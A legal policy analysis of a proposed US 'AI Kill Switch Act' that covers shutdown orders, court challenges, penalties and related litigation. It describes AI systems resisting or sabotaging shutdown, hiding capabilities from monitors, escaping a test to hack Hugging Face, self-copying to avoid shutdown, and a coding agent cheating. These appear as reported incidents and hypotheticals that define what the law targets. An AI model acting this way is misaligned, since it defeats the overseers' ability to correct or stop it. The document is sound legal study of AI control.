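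The developer could also argue that the bill preempts Ohio's ban by implication. The bill would give the US commerce secretary power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the judge in the Line 5 case treated a similar federal power over pipelines as a sign that states had none. But the bill's text supports the opposite reading. It would make the secretary's power the only means by which federal officials, including the president, may restrict a model on that ground, and that provision does not mention state officials. The bill also lists the areas closed to states, and shutdown orders are not on the list.

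The argument would be stronger if the secretary had examined the same model and decided that it could keep running. Ohio could still cite a 2002 case in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats did not prevent a state-law damages claim over a missing guard. A federal decision not to act preempts state law only if it amounts to a judgment that nobody should act. The developer would have to show that the secretary had found the model safe enough to run, not just that the secretary had found the risk less than imminent.

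## A federal order to shut down an AI system

Congress has never passed a statute designed to let a federal official shut down a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department came close to shutting one down with export controls. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the department restricted two models from the developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The restrictions covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

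On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a dedicated shutdown power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. It is not law and was still in a House committee in late November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

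### From the incident to the courtroom

A developer would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, so the secretary might hear of an emergency two weeks late unless somebody else reported it sooner. Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to determine, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred, but the bill does not require a hearing. The order could tell the developer to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the model down.

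The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, along with its operating records. It would also have to notify users and confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would verify this by audit or inspection. Meanwhile the developer could contest the order:

| Time since the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The order applies, even if the developer asks for reconsideration |
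| 48 hours | Last chance to ask the secretary to reconsider |
| 7 days at most | The secretary answers, or the request counts as refused |
| 60 days | Last chance to petition the D.C. Circuit |
| No deadline | The court rules |

The developer does not appear to need the secretary's answer before going to court. But the D.C. Circuit normally will not review an order while the same company's request for reconsideration is pending, so asking the secretary first could delay review by up to a week.

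The bill also sets no end date for the order. Mine inspectors must lift a withdrawal order once the danger has passed, but the secretary would have no such duty after a developer fixed its model. The developer would probably have to ask the secretary to lift the order and sue again if the secretary refused.

### Where a developer would attack the order

The developer's first target would be the finding that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

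- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

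Only the category for deaths and damage requires harm. The secretary could act on a model that resisted shutdown even if nobody had been hurt, but could not act on a prediction that something would happen.

Suppose a model will explain to anyone how to make a nerve agent, but nobody has yet used the instructions. Its developer could argue that no covered incident has occurred, because the model is not hiding anything or resisting shutdown. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such questions, the secretary could reply that it was disobeying its developer in a "high-stakes context", which the bill treats as a loss of control. If the developer had not, the secretary might have to wait for ten deaths before acting, which would make a careless developer harder to stop than a careful one.

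The loss-of-control category is also very broad. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that cheats on a minor task, because the developer did not intend the cheating. A judge would probably look for a narrower meaning and, under *Loper Bright*, would not have to accept the secretary's reading.

A developer could also challenge an order by arguing that the incident happened during testing, since the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. The exclusion lets developers provoke bad behavior during tests without risking a shutdown order, but it may also exclude the incident that prompted the bill. In July 2026 an AI agent built on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began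 inside the test and that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

OpenAI could say that the exclusion covers everything the agent did because it was all part of a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of a controlled environment. The government's reading makes more sense, since nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which leaves OpenAI an argument. The exclusion might also cover the Amazon researchers' discovery about Fable 5. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both events.

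The revenue threshold creates a similar problem for new models. A model released in October 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer could argue that the bill did not yet cover it. The government would answer that the model belongs to a line of products that earned billions. The bill would let the department revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology each year, which could settle this dispute. It gives the department no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so the testing exclusion would stay unless Congress changed it.

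Finally, the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A developer would call a complete shutdown excessive and offer instead to suspend the accounts involved, disable one capability or go back to an earlier version. It could also point out that the bill's section on the rules the department must write refers to a "credible risk" of an incident, while the section on emergency orders mentions only an incident that has occurred. If the incident was over by the time the order arrived, the developer could say that nothing immediate remained to respond to. The secretary would answer that a model that has escaped once may escape again, which is sensible but is a claim about future risk.

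### Whether the court could suspend the order

A developer that received the order would immediately want a stay from the court. Under the bill, a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, but the bill does not address a stay from the D.C. Circuit. Judges expect Congress to be clear when it takes away their usual power to grant a stay, as it did in the Mine Act. Because the drafters ruled out a stay during reconsideration but not during court review, the court would probably conclude that it could grant one.

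That conclusion isn't certain. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), the Defense Department suggested that a different statute, which also sends disputes to the D.C. Circuit, left the judges no authority to grant a stay. The judges refused the stay for other reasons and left the question open.

If the court can grant stays, a developer could ask for an administrative stay within hours, and the judges could let the model run again before they had studied the evidence. A mistaken stay of a few days might do limited damage at a coal plant, but a model that was copying itself onto other companies' computers could become permanently impossible to shut down in that time. If the court cannot grant stays, even a developer with an excellent case would have to keep its model offline until the final ruling, which could take months.

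### What defying the order would cost

A developer that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. How much that would hurt depends on the developer's size:

| Annual revenue from the model | Daily revenue | Maximum penalty compared with daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 14.6 times |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | Equal |
| $36.5 billion | $100 million | One fifth |
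| $73 billion | $200 million | One tenth |

The smallest covered developer could not afford to disobey for long, but a developer with revenue of $100 million a day could profit from disobeying. If half of that revenue pays for computing and other costs that stop when the model stops, obeying the order would cost the developer $50 million a day in lost profit. Defying it would cost at most $20 million a day in penalties, so the developer would gain at least $30 million a day by disobeying. Over 35 days, the time Anthropic waited in 2026 for a ruling on a stay, the gain would reach at least $1.05 billion. If the developer also saw an even chance that the court would strike down the order, and expected to owe nothing in that case, the expected penalty would fall to at most $10 million a day.

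The secretary could impose the penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and would have to consider the developer's good faith. Another loophole is a clause that forgives any "technical defect" that leads to a violation, if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose off switch failed could argue that it owed nothing for those 30 days, when the penalty would otherwise be up to $600 million.

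A court order is a stronger threat. The secretary could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a district judge for an injunction. A company that defied the injunction would be in contempt, and the judge could keep raising the fines until it obeyed. An emergency order against a very large developer might therefore need a court to enforce it, as Governor Whitmer's notice to Enbridge did. Setting the penalty as a multiple of the developer's daily revenue would make the order less dependent on a court.

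### The orders against WeChat and TikTok

The federal government first tried to stop Americans from using popular software in 2020. On August 6, President Trump issued orders against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Commerce Department published the details of the bans on September 18, and the first were due to start two days later.

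A group of WeChat users sued in San Francisco without the company. On September 19 Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban because it raised serious free-speech questions. Many Chinese Americans had no practical substitute for WeChat, and the government had little evidence that a complete ban was needed to address its security concerns. The government could have kept the app off its devices instead, for example.

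TikTok won on different grounds. IEEPA does not let the president regulate personal communications or the exchange of "informational materials", such as films and photographs. On September 27, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the ban on app stores offering TikTok, hours before it would have taken effect, because it probably broke this rule. In October, a Pennsylvania judge blocked further restrictions in a suit by people who made TikTok videos, and Nichols blocked them too in December. President Biden withdrew both of Trump's orders in June 2021.

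Congress then passed a law aimed at TikTok, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024. If ByteDance did not sell the app by January 19, 2025, American companies could no longer distribute or host it. The D.C. Circuit, the only court where a challenge could be filed, upheld the law in December. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law affected free speech, but they accepted that keeping China from collecting data on some 170 million American users was a good reason for it and unrelated to anyone's message.

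TikTok went offline for less than a day. On returning to office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept extending the delay until a group of mostly American investors took control of the app's US business in January 2026. A closure that survives every court challenge can still fail if the president does not want to enforce it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

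Anthropic's disputes with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, are the closest courts have come to reviewing a federal order against an AI model. The government tried to remove Claude, Anthropic's main model, from federal work, but it did not shut Claude down, and ordinary customers could still use it.

The Defense Department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 27,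 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company received notice on March 4. Five days later it filed two suits, because one of the statutes requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. According to Hickey's account of the petition on the legal site Lawfare, that statute allows 60 days to file, as the AI Kill Switch Act does.

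On March 26, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, blocked the government's actions, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. The Defense Department's memorandum said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

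The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to reach the models running on the department's systems, and that the department could have learned this by asking. She also rejected the department's claim of urgency, since it decided when to install new versions. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

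In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on April 8. It accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But it gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI supplier during "an active military conflict", and described the company's risk as "relatively contained". The court agreed to decide the case quickly.

On September 25 the same court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the person's motive. The statute in Lin's case refers to an "adversary" who might "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. The majority thought that training a new version of Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. It also found that the department acted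 because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that other suppliers would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

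The waiting times in these disputes varied widely:

| Federal action | Interim ruling | Final ruling so far |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat ban, September 18, 2020 | Blocked after 1 day | None; Biden withdrew the order |
| TikTok ban, September 18, 2020 | Partly blocked after 9 days | None; Biden withdrew the order |
| TikTok law, April 24, 2024 | No interim relief | Upheld after 268 days |
| Announcements against Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | Blocked after 27 days | Struck down after 181 days |
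| Designation under the 2018 statute, notice on March 4, 2026 | Stay refused after 35 days | Upheld after 205 days |

The September ruling would help a secretary defend a shutdown order. Anthropic objected that the department skipped the advance notice the statute normally requires. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because the company later received the evidence, responded and still lost. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating milder measures for each contractor. A judge who took that view would probably not be strict about whether a shutdown was proportionate.

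The April ruling is a less reliable guide to how the D.C. Circuit would treat a request to stay a shutdown. In that case, the government was choosing what to buy, and the harm fell mostly on one company. A complete shutdown would also hurt every business that had built its products on the model, so the public interest would not entirely favor the government. But the government could point to a danger that had already appeared, which it could not do against Anthropic.

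The two laws might also conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. The Defense Department treated Anthropic as a risk partly because it feared that the company could shut down its models. If the new duty covered models running on the military's own systems, a developer that complied could give the department a reason to exclude its products. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that a shutdown capability required by law is not a supply chain risk.

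### The free-speech argument

A developer would probably also argue that shutting down a model violates the First Amendment. A chatbot produces text, and its developer makes many choices about what it should say, but it is still unsettled whether that makes the output protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

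The government can sometimes close a business even if it deals in speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York seek to close an adult bookstore for a year because people were using it for prostitution, which had nothing to do with the books. A secretary who shut down a model because it broke into computers could likewise argue that the order was aimed at the break-ins and not at speech. New York's highest court later protected the bookstore under the state constitution, but a state constitution cannot stop a federal order.

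The developer would have a stronger case if the order responded to what the model told people. An order to shut down a model for spreading false rumors about an election would restrict speech based on its content, and courts rarely uphold such restrictions. Instructions for making a weapon are a harder case. The bill mostly avoids the problem by defining incidents by the model's behavior, and none of its four categories of incident refers to an opinion or a subject.

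The argument that worked for Anthropic in California is that the government may not punish a company for its executives' criticism, and it applies whether or not a model's output counts as speech. If a president attacked a developer online and the secretary shut down its model a few days later, the developer would have good evidence of retaliation. The secretary would have to show that the incident alone would have led to the same order, which would be easier if the incident was genuine and well documented.

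Users could also sue, as WeChat's users did. Their case would be weaker if the order covered a chatbot and several competitors offered a similar service, because Beeler's decision depended heavily on the lack of a substitute for WeChat.

### Emergency powers the president already has

A president unwilling to wait for Congress might try an existing emergency law such as IEEPA, but it fits most AI accidents poorly because the threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States. It would not cover a model that an American company had lost control of inside its own data center, though it might if foreign hackers were using the model. The president would then face the exceptions that protected TikTok, since much of what people exchange with a chatbot looks like informational material. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also held that IEEPA does not let a president impose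 tariffs, which suggests that the justices will not read its general wording very broadly.

Export controls have been more effective in practice. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer generally could not challenge a restriction as arbitrary under that law. It could still claim that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The controls also would not stop a developer from serving Americans if it could check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do.

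Under an older law, the Communications Act of 1934, the president may close any "facility or station for wire communication" during a war or under a threat of war. A data center's network connections might count, but the president would be asking a court to apply telegraph-era language to a new technology. The law would not apply to an accident in peacetime.

The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid most of these disputes because Congress would directly give the secretary the power to order a shutdown. A developer could no longer claim that officials had used a law written for another purpose, and would instead have to argue about what counts as a covered incident.

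### Drafting an order that would hold

The bill already denies a stay while the secretary reconsiders. Congress could also forbid the court to grant one. That would keep a dangerous model off until a judge had seen the evidence, but a mistaken order would cost a developer earning $100 million a day $3.5 billion in revenue over 35 days and $20.5 billion over 205. A secretary could also abuse the power without ever winning a case, by shutting down a model to make its developer accept a contract. The company might give in within a week. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. A safer rule would bar a stay for perhaps 14 days and then end the order unless the court extended it.

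Sending every challenge to one court avoids contradictory rulings. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington within a month, on much the same facts but under different statutes. The bill lets a developer petition the D.C. Circuit but does not expressly bar suits in other courts. Users and business customers might therefore ask district judges around the country to block an order, so the drafters would need to address those suits too.

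A drawback of using a single court is that three judges may settle the matter for the whole country. They would also usually be limited to the agency's record, whereas Lin relied partly on officials' social media posts and considered an email that was missing from the government's record. If officials ordered a shutdown out of revenge, the best evidence would probably be in messages like these, and the bill gives the developer no clear way to obtain them.

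The bill's short deadlines fall mainly on the developer. It would have 48 hours to work out what its model had done, which its own engineers might not yet know. The secretary must answer within five days but can refuse by staying silent, so the deadline does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider the evidence. Requiring the secretary to give written reasons would improve the developer's chance of exposing a mistake and give the court something to review. Congress could also require the court to rule within 30 days, but judges working that fast might rely heavily on the government's account of a technology they barely understood.

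The duty to preserve the weights makes a mistaken order easier to reverse. If the developer wins, it can switch the same model back on, and in the meantime experts can test whether the government was right about it. But somebody can steal a preserved model, and officials who wanted it for themselves would know that a complete copy existed. Preservation also does little to protect the developer's business. After 205 days, many customers would have moved to a competitor, and the model might be nearly out of date.

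The bill has no provision on compensation. A developer could claim that the shutdown was a taking, but the wartime gold mine owners lost a similar claim. Guaranteed payment might reduce developers' resistance to an order, but at $50 million a day in lost profit, a 205-day shutdown would cost taxpayers $10.25 billion. Some of that could go to a company whose carelessness had caused the incident. Congress could limit payment to orders that a court found unlawful. A developer would then get nothing if the secretary had acted lawfully on reasonable evidence that later turned out to be wrong.
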